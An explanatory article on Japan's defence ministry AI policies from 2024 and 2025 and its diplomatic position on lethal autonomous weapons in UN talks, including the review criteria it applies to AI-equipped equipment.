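# Japan's Ministry of Defense policy on AI and Japan's position on autonomous weapons

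## Japan's position on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2014 to May 2024

Japan's Ministry of Defense (MOD) runs the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), the country's armed forces. The ministry published its first policy on using artificial intelligence in July 2024, rules for developing AI-equipped defence equipment in June 2025, and a revised policy, the Defense AI Vision, on 27 November 2026. Since 2014 Japanese diplomats have also taken part in United Nations talks on weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person directing each attack. Japan holds that states should not allow lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. It does not insist that international rules on such weapons be legally binding.

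### The treaty and the law

Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States have never agreed on a definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports that most states accept a working description of LAWS as weapons that, once someone has switched them on, can choose and attack a target with no further action by an operator. Russia and Türkiye want a proper definition before they will discuss rules.

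The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them, which offers a precedent for acting early. Informal meetings on LAWS began in 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, and it first met in November 2017. Decisions require consensus, so any single state can block them. Akimoto (2019) points out in *International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)* that the other members could not adopt a new protocol if the United States and Russia chose to block it.

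International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon. For the three rules that matter most here, Japan uses the wording in an annex to the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which it submitted jointly with the United States, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The rule of distinction allows forces to attack only combatants and other military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires forces to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Each rule calls for a judgment about a particular place and time, and much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about how far in advance a person can make that judgment.

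### "No plans": 2014 to 2019

Japan set out its basic position at the first meeting, in May 2014. By Akimoto's account, Ambassador Toshio Sano told the other delegations that Japan would not develop fully autonomous weapons but would continue researching "non-lethal autonomous technology for defense purposes". In 2015 the government promised not to build robots "with humans out of the loop". The phrase comes from a common three-way classification of weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon fires only on command; with a human on the loop, a person supervises the weapon and can override it; with humans out of the loop, the weapon fires without human command or supervision. In 2016 Japan raised a further concern, which has remained part of its position ever since, that the technologies usable for LAWS are very close to those of civilian robotics.

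Ministers repeated the promise in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Defense Minister Itsunori Onodera said in February 2018 that the MOD had no plans to develop LAWS, though it would research AI to keep SDF personnel safe and reduce their burden. Legislators in both the ruling and opposition parties wanted LAWS banned or at least regulated, but the government thought a treaty was premature.

Akimoto attributes Japan's reluctance to support a ban to its stake in robotics, the appeal of AI to a force that recruits from a shrinking population, and the alliance with the United States, which did not want a ban either. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Officials themselves voiced the concern about civilian technology, and a former defence minister, Satoshi Morimoto, made the population argument in public, but Akimoto infers the alliance's influence from theories of international relations.

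On 25 March 2019 Ambassador Nobushige Takamizawa said in Geneva that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so (Associated Press, *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms*, 2019). He also said that autonomous weapons under human oversight had benefits, such as saving labour and reducing collateral damage. Two weeks earlier Komeito, then the junior party in the governing coalition, had asked the foreign minister to work for a political declaration or a code of conduct within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and Japan's diplomacy roughly followed that course.

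Later in 2019 the CCW states endorsed 11 Guiding Principles. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to LAWS, and humans keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. Armed forces should operate such systems within a responsible chain of human command and control. States must review the legality of new weapons and should assess their risks from design to deployment. Other principles cover hacking, acquisition by terrorists and the protection of peaceful technology. None of the 11 is a ban, but Japan later made a responsible chain of command part of its test for which weapons to forbid.

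### The draft articles of March 2023

In March 2023, Japan and five partners submitted a full text of seven articles to the expert group, and Poland joined them in May. Under Article 1, states must not design an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to conduct engagements that would invariably cause disproportionate civilian harm, or to conduct engagements for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop an autonomous weapon only if its users can anticipate and control its effects as the principles of distinction and proportionality require. Developers should test the weapon, review its legality, and consider limiting its targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. They should also consider ways to reduce automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

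Article 2 allows a combatant to rely on autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether such reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. Articles 3 to 5 apply distinction, proportionality and precaution. For example, a commander weighing proportionality should consider whether civilians will be present in the area while the weapon operates, how many military targets it is likely to meet there, and how reliably it identifies them. The commander makes this judgment before launch, for an area and a period, and nothing in the text requires a person to look at each target. Article 6 covers accountability through training, understandable controls, and the reporting and investigation of incidents. Under Article 7, the text creates no legal obligation, because the six governments regard it as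 clarifying existing law.

Japan (2023) explained the approach to the group that month. Japan thought weapons should be judged by whether they conform with international humanitarian law. It said it was wrong to judge a weapon solely by its degree of autonomy, and undesirable to define prohibitions with labels such as "fully autonomous".

The group's own report of May 2023 adopted part of this. *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介* (有本, 2025), a Japanese lawyer's survey of the talks, says that 88 states took part in that session, including the United States, China and Russia, and that the report includes limits on targets, duration, area and scale, to be applied where necessary. Acheson (2023), writing in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* for a disarmament group that wants a treaty, judged the outcome far short of what the danger requires, given that most delegations had asked for clear prohibitions.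 Both accounts can be right, because the major military powers accepted the list of limits, but "where necessary" lets each of them decide when to apply it. Japan and its partners submitted the draft articles again in 2025, with Czechia and the three Baltic states among the new sponsors (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

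The CCW talks concern weapons. Armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and suggest targets, and for this wider field the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. The US State Department described it as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines", in words that MeriTalk quoted at the time. Few states signed up at first. Washington then dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command and control, which some governments read as legitimising nuclear weapons, Palayer and Bruun report, and it issued the revised version in November 2023. Under its ten measures, states should:

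1. ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles;
2. take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within international law, and consider how it could help protect civilians;
3. have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons;
4. work to minimise unintended bias;
5. ensure that personnel take appropriate care in developing and using AI;
6. use methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit;
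7. train the people who use AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and resist automation bias;
8. give each capability an explicit, well-defined use;
9. test it rigorously throughout its life, and monitor systems that go on learning;
10. build in safeguards, such as the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

These are rules of good management and do not ban any kind of weapon. Endorsing states also agree to release "appropriate information" on how they follow the rules, but each state decides how much to release.

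Japan joined the declaration on 13 November 2023. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. ISHIKANE Kimihiro* (2023), Japan's ambassador to the United Nations said that the country "fully endorses" the declaration, called for more openness about military AI, and presented the declaration as a complement to the CCW talks. That month, the South China Morning Post counted 46 endorsing countries, including the United States but not China. The endorsers held their first plenary meeting in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Their number had reached 58 by the end of December 2024.

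Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in February 2026, dates the halt in this work to the change of US administration in 2025. In October of that year, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI of a kind it had previously supported. In 2026, the text and each endorser's undertaking to apply it remain. Japan's undertaking does not depend on the meetings, but no working group now compares what the endorsers do.

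The Netherlands began the separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and South Korea took them up. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners attend, and each summit ends with a new non-binding document. Japan supported both of the later documents. It was among 61 states behind the Seoul "Blueprint for Action" of September 2024, by the count in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists it among the 45 endorsers of the February 2026 document from A Coruña. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña text, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), so Japan has continued to support voluntary rules on military AI when its main ally has not.

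### The working paper of May 2024

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on LAWS. Japan and the rest of the G7 voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China and Israel abstained, according to a Japanese-language briefing by the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (2025). Japan's reply, submitted on 24 May 2024, is the fullest statement of its position (Japan, 2024).

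Japan argues first that states should regulate weapons rather than technologies. It says rules aimed at autonomy itself could discourage civilian research. It also argues that autonomy is a matter of degree and the technology keeps changing, so it is hard to use a weapon's level of autonomy to decide whether to ban it. Japan would instead ask which functions make a weapon impossible to use lawfully, and states can work on that question without a definition of LAWS. The point about civilian research is partly a defence of Japanese industry. The point about degrees is stronger. An old-fashioned landmine, for example, explodes when a victim steps on it, without anyone deciding to fire, yet it contains no advanced technology.

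Japan concedes that IHL does not explicitly mention human involvement, but argues that the law still requires it. Without human involvement, a weapon may not operate as its users intend, and civilians may come to unexpected harm. It may also be difficult to identify the commander or operator responsible for the result. Finally, IHL places its duties on the parties to a conflict, not on machines, so there must be humans who can answer for what happens.

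The step about unexpected harm depends on the state of the technology. Japan writes that such weapons have "not necessarily" reached the stage of ensuring compliance, "at least in the present moment", and a sufficiently reliable machine would weaken the objection. The two steps about responsibility would hold however much the machine improved, but they establish only that someone must be answerable for an attack, not that a person must approve it. Other governments read the same law differently. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) summarises Australia as finding no express requirement of human control in IHL, and Brazil as finding an implicit requirement of "meaningful human control". Japan's position is between the two. It requires human involvement, a term it uses to cover control, judgment and supervision, and says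 that the amount may vary with the weapon and the situation.

On this basis, Japan identifies two classes of weapon that no state should develop or use. The first consists of weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. These weapons are already unlawful, and Palayer and Bruun found that their prohibition was undisputed in the expert group. Any new prohibition must therefore come from the second class, which Japan describes as "Autonomous weapon systems with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement". Japan adds that these weapons do not involve an appropriate level of human judgment and cannot be operated within a responsible chain of human command and control.

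That class is narrow, since the weapon must be lethal and have no human involvement at all. On the plainest reading, appropriate judgment must also be missing and a responsible chain of command must be impossible, because "and" joins the two conditions. "Cannot" refers to the weapon's capability, so careless use of a controllable weapon would not bring it into the class. The delegation's Japanese summary is slightly wider, covering weapons whose operation under such a chain cannot be ensured (確保できない). Neither version specifies what level of judgment is "appropriate".

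Arab News Japan's *Japan renounces lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report from the Jiji news agency, reported Japan as saying that the development and use of autonomous weapons systems "must not be permitted internationally", but left out Japan's conditions. Japan's own description of autonomous weapons covers every system that selects and attacks targets without further intervention after activation, and Japan wants to prohibit only some of these systems. The 2024 wording is also in some tension with Japan's objection in March 2023 to labels like "fully autonomous". It comes close to such a label, although its test is the human role and not the sophistication of the machine.

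Japan proposes restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. It considers controls or limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, geographical area and scale particularly important, using means such as self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms. It proposes no numerical limits and no ban on weapons that target people. In the 2024 talks, New Zealand, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to confine LAWS to attacking objects in places without civilians. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom replied that lawfulness depends on context. Japan's flexible limits are closer to the view of these three states.

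The paper also contains national commitments, some firmer than others. Japan says it "will not" research, develop or operate weapons whose use would violate domestic or international law, but says only that it "does not intend" to develop lethal weapons completely without human involvement. It considers legal reviews of new weapons important but leaves the method to each country. Two months later, the MOD promised its own development rules, and in June 2025 it turned this position into review criteria.

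### Three invented weapons

The following weapons are illustrations and do not describe real systems.

A hypothetical armed drone stays in the air for weeks and attacks whatever its software classifies as hostile, with no officer in charge and no built-in means of receiving orders or a recall signal. Japan would forbid this drone because it meets every condition for the class of weapons without human involvement. If the same drone could accept orders but a negligent force assigned nobody to give them, it would fall outside the class on the narrow reading, because it could operate within a chain of command. The force might still be breaking the law, but Japan treats the unlawful use of a weapon as a separate question from whether the weapon itself is unlawful.

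A second example is a missile that a ship's commander launches into a stretch of sea 20 kilometres across, after checking that the area is clear of civilian traffic. The missile searches for warships of a set type for 40 minutes. If it finds one, it attacks with no further human decision. Otherwise it destroys itself. This is an autonomous weapon by Japan's own description, but it falls outside the forbidden class because a responsible commander judged the target type, the place and the time. Japan would permit it under restrictions if it could tell warships from ferries reliably enough. Japan's disagreement with many campaigners is sharpest in this case because nobody can intervene once the missile is in flight.

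A gun that finds and tracks targets automatically but fires only when an operator approves each shot is not an autonomous weapon under Japan's definition, because it does not engage targets without further intervention. IHL still applies to it. The operator's approval may also involve little judgment, since someone who has two seconds to decide and has never seen the software make a mistake will probably approve every shot. A missile whose commander thought hard before launch could involve more human judgment than this gun, and Japan's paper offers no way to compare them.

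### Effective rules or binding rules

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, urged governments to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Guterres regards it as morally repugnant to give machines the power to take human life. In the 2024 report that drew on governments' submissions, he called for a ban on LAWS that function without human control or oversight, that cannot comply with IHL, or that target people, and for regulation of the rest. Japan's proposal matches the second ban, covers part of the first and leaves out the third. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty. Its research arm, Automated Decision Research, found clear support for a binding instrument in 35 of the 58 submissions from states and groups of states.

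Japan argues that the outcome needs "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It considers rules effective only if they are universal, which requires the states with advanced technology to take part. *Statement by Mr. UMETSU Shigeru* (Umetsu, 2024), from June 2024, favours the CCW because its 127 members include the major stakeholders, and rules they form by consensus are most likely to work. Japan would also count codes of conduct, guidelines, shared good practice and political declarations as progress.

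The reply has some force, because a treaty that the leading military powers refuse to join does not bind the armed forces most likely to build these weapons. Akimoto compares the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 countries supported and no nuclear-armed state had signed. But states that take part in talks may not keep to what they agree, and the Political Declaration is an awkward example for Japan. The United States, the most technologically advanced state, wrote it, and the joint work ended when the US government changed. A treaty would not guarantee compliance either, but a state would have to take a formal step to leave it.

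States can adopt binding law by consensus. The CCW's existing protocols bind the states that accept them, and governments such as Bulgaria and Chile proposed another protocol for autonomous weapons. Japan's formula allows for a binding protocol but does not insist on one. Because any CCW member can block consensus, this eases some of the pressure on opponents of a treaty. Supporters could also pursue a treaty in the General Assembly, where, as Just Security notes, they would not need consensus, though the major powers might stay away.

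Pressure for rules on autonomous weapons has grown since then. In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross again called for urgent rules (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). By September, more than 70 states supported the expert group's draft text as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The CCW's Review Conference took up the question in November.

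## The July 2024 Basic Policy on using AI

The MOD published its first policy on AI, the *Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI* (2024), on 2 July 2024, less than six weeks after Japan sent the United Nations its working paper on LAWS. In its English summary of the later development rules, *Responsible AI Application Guideline* (2025), the ministry calls the policy its "Artificial Intelligence Strategy". Much of the policy concerns data, staff and office work, and only a small part concerns weapons.

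### Why the ministry wrote it

Defense Minister Minoru Kihara gave two reasons for the policy on the day it was released (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara*, 2024). Warfare was changing, with cyberattacks and the use of AI to help commanders make decisions, and Japan's population was shrinking and ageing. The population problem already affects the SDF. Sato (2025), in *The personnel base of the Japan Self-Defense Forces*, warns that even the most advanced fighter aircraft have little strategic value without enough people to operate them.

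The ministry also cites an American programme called ASTARTE, which explores AI for command and control, and reports that China is strengthening its AI-equipped drones. Japan's defence strategy of December 2022 had already called for using AI in unmanned systems and to support commanders' decisions.

The MOD also wanted to give a common direction to its existing AI projects, which ranged from translation to target identification. Its organisations had each built their own information systems, and the ministry wanted the Ground, Maritime and Air SDF to share data and specialists, both of which were scarce. It also hoped that publishing its plans would reassure voters and foreign partners and show companies what kind of work to expect.

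### When to use AI

The ministry acknowledges that AI has no settled definition. It uses the term for systems built on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large amounts of data, and includes generative AI such as ChatGPT. It excludes older rule-based software, which follows instructions people wrote in advance, because machine learning brings new problems, such as bias from unbalanced training data. The policy therefore covers different systems from Japan's position on LAWS. It applies to translation software but not to a weapon that attacks by fixed rules, even though such a weapon can be autonomous in the sense of the 2024 working paper.

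The ministry starts with AI's limits. It says AI applies learned patterns to a task someone has set and returns an answer that is probably right. In its view, AI handles unprecedented situations badly and cannot take in everything happening around people and work out what the problem is. The ministry therefore says people must identify the problem first and then ask whether AI would help, and it warns against adopting AI for its own sake. Its account of AI's limits described the technology of 2024 and has become less accurate as models have improved. The rule about identifying the problem first can be justified without that account, because the ministry would still be responsible for whatever it chose to automate.

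In the ministry's view, a task suits AI if it has four features:

1. people have identified the problem to solve;
2. a correct answer exists, or at least one that people believe to be correct;
3. one of AI's functions can solve the problem;
4. the ministry can obtain data of sufficient quality and quantity for the AI to learn from.

The functions are classification, anomaly detection, regression (predicting a number), language processing, and choosing the best action through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions in an environment, such as a simulation, and receives a reward for good results. This generates its training data, so a footnote relaxes the fourth condition by not always requiring the ministry to secure data beforehand. Someone must still build a realistic environment and choose a sensible reward.

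Two hypothetical examples show how the conditions work. Suppose a helicopter unit wants to know how many rotor bearings to order for the next six months. People have identified the problem, and predicting a quantity is a regression task. Years of supply and fault records provide the data. After six months the unit will know how many bearings it used, so it can check the forecast against a correct answer. The task meets all four conditions, at least in peacetime. In a war the helicopters might fly far more hours in worse weather than the records reflect, and the forecasts could go wrong. The ministry discusses this weakness, which engineers call domain shift, in which accuracy drops because the data in use no longer resemble the training data.

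Suppose a neighbouring state's coast guard surrounds a Japanese island in a way that no state has tried before, and the government wants to know whether an invasion will follow. People can state the question, but there are no earlier cases to learn from and no known right answer. There may not be an answer yet, because the neighbour's decision could depend on how Japan responds. Reinforcement learning would not help either, because a simulation would have to include the neighbour's intentions, which the government is trying to discover. AI could still count the ships in satellite images or translate radio broadcasts, since each of these smaller tasks can meet the conditions by itself.

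### The seven priority areas

The ministry chose seven areas to focus on, though it encourages staff to try AI elsewhere if it might solve a problem.

| Area | A use the ministry describes |
|---|---|
| Target detection and identification | Picking out targets in radar tracks and in satellite and aerial images |
| Information gathering and analysis | Sorting through social media, radio signals and images |
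| Command and control | Offering a commander possible courses of action |
| Logistics support | Forecasting demand for parts and repairs |
| Unmanned systems | Controlling a drone and choosing its actions |
| Cybersecurity | Spotting suspicious behaviour on a network |
| Administrative work | Translating documents |

Command and control fits the second condition poorly. When a commander must choose between two plans, there is seldom a known correct answer, and there may not be one even after the battle. The ministry's wording can be read to allow this use because it accepts an answer that people believe to be correct, but a condition read so loosely excludes very little.

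The list also mixes uses with very different consequences. The ministry includes better targeting under command and control, and greater autonomy under unmanned systems. It does not rank the areas by risk or set stricter terms for those closest to the use of force. Sharma (2024), in *Japan's AI defence policy*, expected the ministry to use AI less in sensitive areas than in administration and logistics. That may happen in practice, but the Basic Policy does not require it.

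### Human involvement and civilian principles

The ministry says that in all seven areas AI only supports human judgment, and that its users must ensure human involvement. The ministry takes this position from civilian sources. Under principles the government adopted in 2019, AI is an advanced tool that assists people, who decide for themselves how to use it.

The policy does not specify what human involvement consists of, such as which decisions need a person's approval or how much time and information that person should have. The same sentence on human involvement applies to a translation tool, where a mistake may waste an hour, and to a targeting aid, where it may kill people.

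The MOD took its principles on risk from the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two civilian ministries issued in April 2024. The voluntary guidelines are for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in their work, including public bodies. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, one of the two, describes them as risk-based, meaning organisations should take more care where harm is more likely or more serious. The MOD reprints passages under nine headings: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and innovation. JIPDEC (2025), a Japanese foundation that works on digital policy, lists a tenth, fair competition, which the MOD left out.

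Some of the passages apply well to military systems. Under these, organisations should keep AI under human control, guard against automation bias, and keep logs of how a system learned and what it produced. Developers should consider how a system will perform in unexpected conditions, and document their work so outsiders can check it where possible.

The MOD says, however, that it would be wrong to apply everything in the guidelines to defence, and the guidelines themselves acknowledge that public bodies may need a different approach. The ministry reprints the parts it considers important without explaining why it left out the rest. Principles written for businesses also give little help in telling soldiers from civilians, and for that the ministry relies on the law of armed conflict. It repeats the working paper's promise about unlawful weapons and adds that it must confirm the legality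 of equipment that uses AI, but does not say who will do so or how. The Basic Policy reprints text from the first version of the civilian guidelines, which the two ministries updated to version 1.1 in March 2025.

### Data, staff and generative AI

The condition on data was the hardest of the four for the ministry to meet. It began building a data system for AI only in fiscal 2023, which started in April 2023. It admits that it had not been properly organised to use data before then, when some work was still done on paper.

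The ministry planned to find out what data each organisation held, label the data, and agree common formats for whatever the services needed to share. The SDF would move its separate systems to a shared cloud as each came up for replacement. Staff could then collect new data from an AI system in use, analyse them, retrain the system and send the improved version back to the units. Because military data are scarcer than civilian data, the ministry also proposed research into AI that can learn from small amounts of data, and suggested holding exercises partly to collect more.

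The policy divides the specialists it needs into people who prepare data, engineers who adapt AI models, and leaders who run projects from planning to evaluation. Ordinary users need to know at least that AI can invent facts and that a person must make the final judgment. The ministry runs courses at several levels, but considers it unrealistic for SDF personnel to do all the work. It has paid outside advisers since fiscal 2020 and has hired AI and data analysts from the private sector since fiscal 2021.

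The ministry noted that generative AI services might train their models on whatever staff typed in, and it planned to reduce such risks as far as possible. It also expected staff to learn by using the tools, and said it would deal with problems as they emerged.

### The 2025 review

On 20 June 2025, outside reviewers questioned officials about the programme through which the ministry buys AI advice and training. They chose it partly as a way to examine the ministry's AI work more broadly. The programme's budget for fiscal 2025 was ¥118 million. According to the reviewers' written findings, the ministry's total AI budget was ¥90.6 billion in fiscal 2023, ¥85.0 billion in 2024 and ¥54.7 billion in 2025.

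According to the programme's review sheet, the ministry spent about two-thirds of the programme's money in fiscal 2024. It obtained advice in 42 cases, compared with 25 planned, and trained 382 people, compared with 230 planned. A survey of the trainees found that 75.8% had improved their knowledge or skills, below the target of 80% but above the previous year's 61.4%. Only one company, the Mitsubishi Research Institute, bid for the main adviser contract.

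The reviewers supported the use of AI in defence but could not see the ministry's overall aim or what it thought was holding adoption back. They judged the programme too small both to produce experts and to raise the general level of knowledge. According to the ministry's minutes, one reviewer compared the programme's budget to what a private company spends on training. The reviewers also asked the ministry to show, as far as it could, what its large AI budgets had achieved, and to measure the effects of its trials.

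The reviewers' sharpest criticism was of how the ministry measured success. It counted the AI projects it carried out each year as a result of the advice it had bought, but one reviewer pointed out that it had probably planned those projects anyway. The official in charge replied that the ministry was still working out its measures by trial and error. It could measure the hours that AI saves in drafting answers for parliament, but not so easily the effect of AI on command and control. The second condition raises the same difficulty, because the ministry will struggle to tell whether AI is helping if it cannot say what a good result looks like. The reviewers did not examine the individual projects, so their findings show only that the ministry could not yet demonstrate what the projects had achieved, not that they had failed.

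### A late start?

Japan's policy came several years after those of the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Tomida Haruka, an MOD official writing in a personal capacity, acknowledges this in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), but says work was already under way in all seven areas, including research on teaming crewed with uncrewed aircraft and a system to support unit commanders' decisions. An official has an interest in this reading, but the ministry's figures partly support it. The review sheet lists 30 AI projects in fiscal 2022 and 40 in fiscal 2023, all before the policy existed, though it does not show how many reached units in the field.

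Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026) gives a less encouraging assessment in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*. He finds that almost two years after the policy, progress has been "modest and incremental" and mostly in institutions and procedures, while work on the technology itself consists mainly of finding out what works. Japan had started research before it published a policy, but it was still at an early stage of using the results.

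Sharma and Hinata-Yamaguchi explain the slow pace differently. Sharma emphasises culture. After the Second World War, Japanese academics and civilians turned away from military research, and the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, issued statements against it in 1950 and 1967. Sharma adds that large companies still fear that working on military AI would hurt their image. Hinata-Yamaguchi puts more weight on a cautious bureaucracy that resists changes to its institutions and procedures. He also points to shortages of software specialists, data centres and secure electricity supplies.

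Neither author measures how much each obstacle matters, and several would be hard to tell apart from outside. A project may stall because officials are timid or because nobody has usable data, and the ministry's admissions about its data make the second explanation at least as plausible. The Basic Policy addresses data and staff but contains no plan for the electricity. Funding is also less certain than it looked in 2024, when Sharma reported that the defence AI budget would double to ¥200 billion in fiscal 2024. The reviewers had a figure of ¥85.0 billion, lower than the year before, although the two totals may not count the same things.

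### No review procedure

The four conditions help staff judge whether a task suits AI, but the policy does not require any office to check that judgment or require a project that fails a condition to stop. The ministry planned for a cross-departmental committee to share good practice and lessons, but gave it no stated power to reject a system.

The ministry promised separate guidelines for equipment research and development. These would put Japan's international commitments into practice, including its statement that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons and its support for the Political Declaration. Defense Minister Nakatani announced the guidelines on 6 June 2025 and presented them as a product of the Basic Policy (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). For the later stages, when the SDF adopt and operate AI-equipped systems, the ministry promised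 only to keep studying how to ensure responsible use.

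## The June 2025 guidelines for developing AI-equipped defence equipment

On 6 June 2025, the MOD issued the development rules it had promised. The English translation is titled *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025). The rules are a ministry guideline, not a law, but the ministry expects its project teams to comply.

### Aims and scope

The guidelines, which Defense Minister Nakatani announced, are meant to manage the risks of AI in the ministry's research and development and to help companies predict what the ministry will require. The ministry hopes this predictability will lead to more use of AI in equipment. The two aims mostly support each other, since a company that knows early which weapons the ministry will refuse can avoid wasting money on them.

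Hinata-Yamaguchi argues that Japan also wants to convince its allies that it can protect AI systems. They have worried about Japan's information security since Chinese hackers got into its defence networks. This is not one of the ministry's stated aims, and the review criteria contain only one question about security.

Like the Basic Policy, the guidelines apply to machine learning. They cover work from the concept stage to the end of development. In the English translation, they apply "primarily" to prototype projects, but the original Japanese term (原則として) is closer to "as a rule". They set no procedure for buying a finished system or using one in the field.

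In *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), a set of slides, the ministry lists four unmanned vehicle projects as its research on AI-equipped equipment:

- a combat-support surface vessel (fiscal 2024 to 2030);
- a long-endurance underwater vehicle (fiscal 2019 to 2024);
- a system of ground vehicles (fiscal 2025 to 2027);
- AI for unmanned aircraft (fiscal 2022 to 2027).

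The slide on the ground vehicles shows them gathering information, keeping watch, carrying supplies and patients, and destroying enemy ground vehicles. A single project can therefore include very different risks.

### Classification

The first step is to determine whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability in the system that contains the equipment. If it does not, the equipment is low-risk. The project team checks its own work against the technical requirements at ordinary progress meetings, and no separate panel reviews it.

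If the output affects a destructive function, the project must pass a legal and policy review to continue. Projects that pass are classified as "high-risk" and also undergo technical reviews.

"Risk" has a narrow meaning here because the ministry wrote the test with LAWS in mind. Software that decides which wounded soldier a vehicle collects first would be low-risk, although a mistake could kill someone. But the test is broader than the debate about LAWS because it covers destructive functions as well as lethal ones. A machine that attacks only other machines would therefore still go to review. The ministry does not define "destructive capability", so it is unclear how to classify equipment such as a radar jammer.

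### The legal and policy review

Before a project begins, reviewers question the project team at a ministry meeting that makes overall decisions about AI-equipped equipment. The reviewers include legal experts and the ministry's specialist offices. No prototype exists yet, so they examine the planned functions and how the equipment is expected to be used.

Under requirement A-1, a project must be able to comply with international law, including international humanitarian law, and with Japanese law. The reviewers ask whether the concept includes measures against unnecessary suffering, whether it allows for distinction, proportionality and precaution, and whether any other law would prevent the equipment's use. A-1 adds no new law, but the ministry includes it because compliance has been central to the international debate.

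Requirement A-2 rules out autonomous lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. The ministry took this requirement from the 2024 working paper, which seems to forbid a weapon only if it lacks both appropriate human judgment and a responsible chain of command.

The reviewers apply a stricter test. They ask whether the concept both allows for appropriate human judgment and ensures operation within a responsible chain of human command, so the answer is no if either is missing. A plan for a controllable drone with nobody in command might escape the working paper's ban, but it would probably have trouble in this review. The ministry does not state whether one unfavorable answer is enough to fail a project.

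Like the working paper, the guidelines give no measure of "appropriate" judgment, so the reviewers would have to decide whether a commander's choices before launch are enough for a missile that nobody can recall.

### The technical review

The technical reviewers check whether a prototype has the functions it needs to keep meeting requirement A in service, and whether the team has reduced the risks. They are ministry personnel with specialist knowledge of AI, and they consult outside experts when necessary. They meet at milestones, such as before project launch, design approval, testing and operation.

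Requirement B has seven parts. The table gives one of the reviewers' questions for each, in shortened form.

| Requirement | A question the reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| B-1 Human responsibility | Can the operator step in and control the system at the right time and to the right degree? |
| B-2 Operator understanding | Does the design include measures against relying on the AI too much? |
| B-3 Fairness | Has the team confirmed that the model's bias stays within an acceptable level? |
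| B-4 Verifiability and transparency | Can someone later check the methods, data and algorithms that went into the system? |
| B-5 Reliability and validity | Has the team considered using data that simulate real operations throughout development? |
| B-6 Safety | Does a safety mechanism reduce the risk of malfunctions and serious accidents? |
| B-7 Compliance with law | Has the team considered measures to keep the equipment's use within the law and internal rules? |

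These questions would make a careless team think about problems it might otherwise miss, but many of them concern only whether a measure exists, not how well it works. B-7, for example, requires only that a team has considered measures. The ministry also sets no maximum error rate for any kind of equipment. It could have required each project to set its own limit before testing, since one figure could hardly suit both a mine detector and a gun.

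The guidelines set a clear consequence for failure only in the legal and policy review. They do not say what happens to a prototype that fails a technical review, so the panel might demand changes, delay the project or recommend ending it. The ministry wants reviewers to confirm both requirements at milestones until development ends, but it specifies legal reviewers only for the meeting before the project starts. A panel of AI specialists reviews B-7.

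The ministry recommends involving future users early. Units would try out prototypes, report on them and receive improved versions. They would take over risk management once testing had reduced the risks to a level they could handle. Following this recommendation is not a condition for passing a review.

### The American toolkit

An annex shows how teams can answer the technical questions with the *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a US Defense Department collection of mostly open-source tools. The ministry offers it as reference material, so teams do not have to use it.

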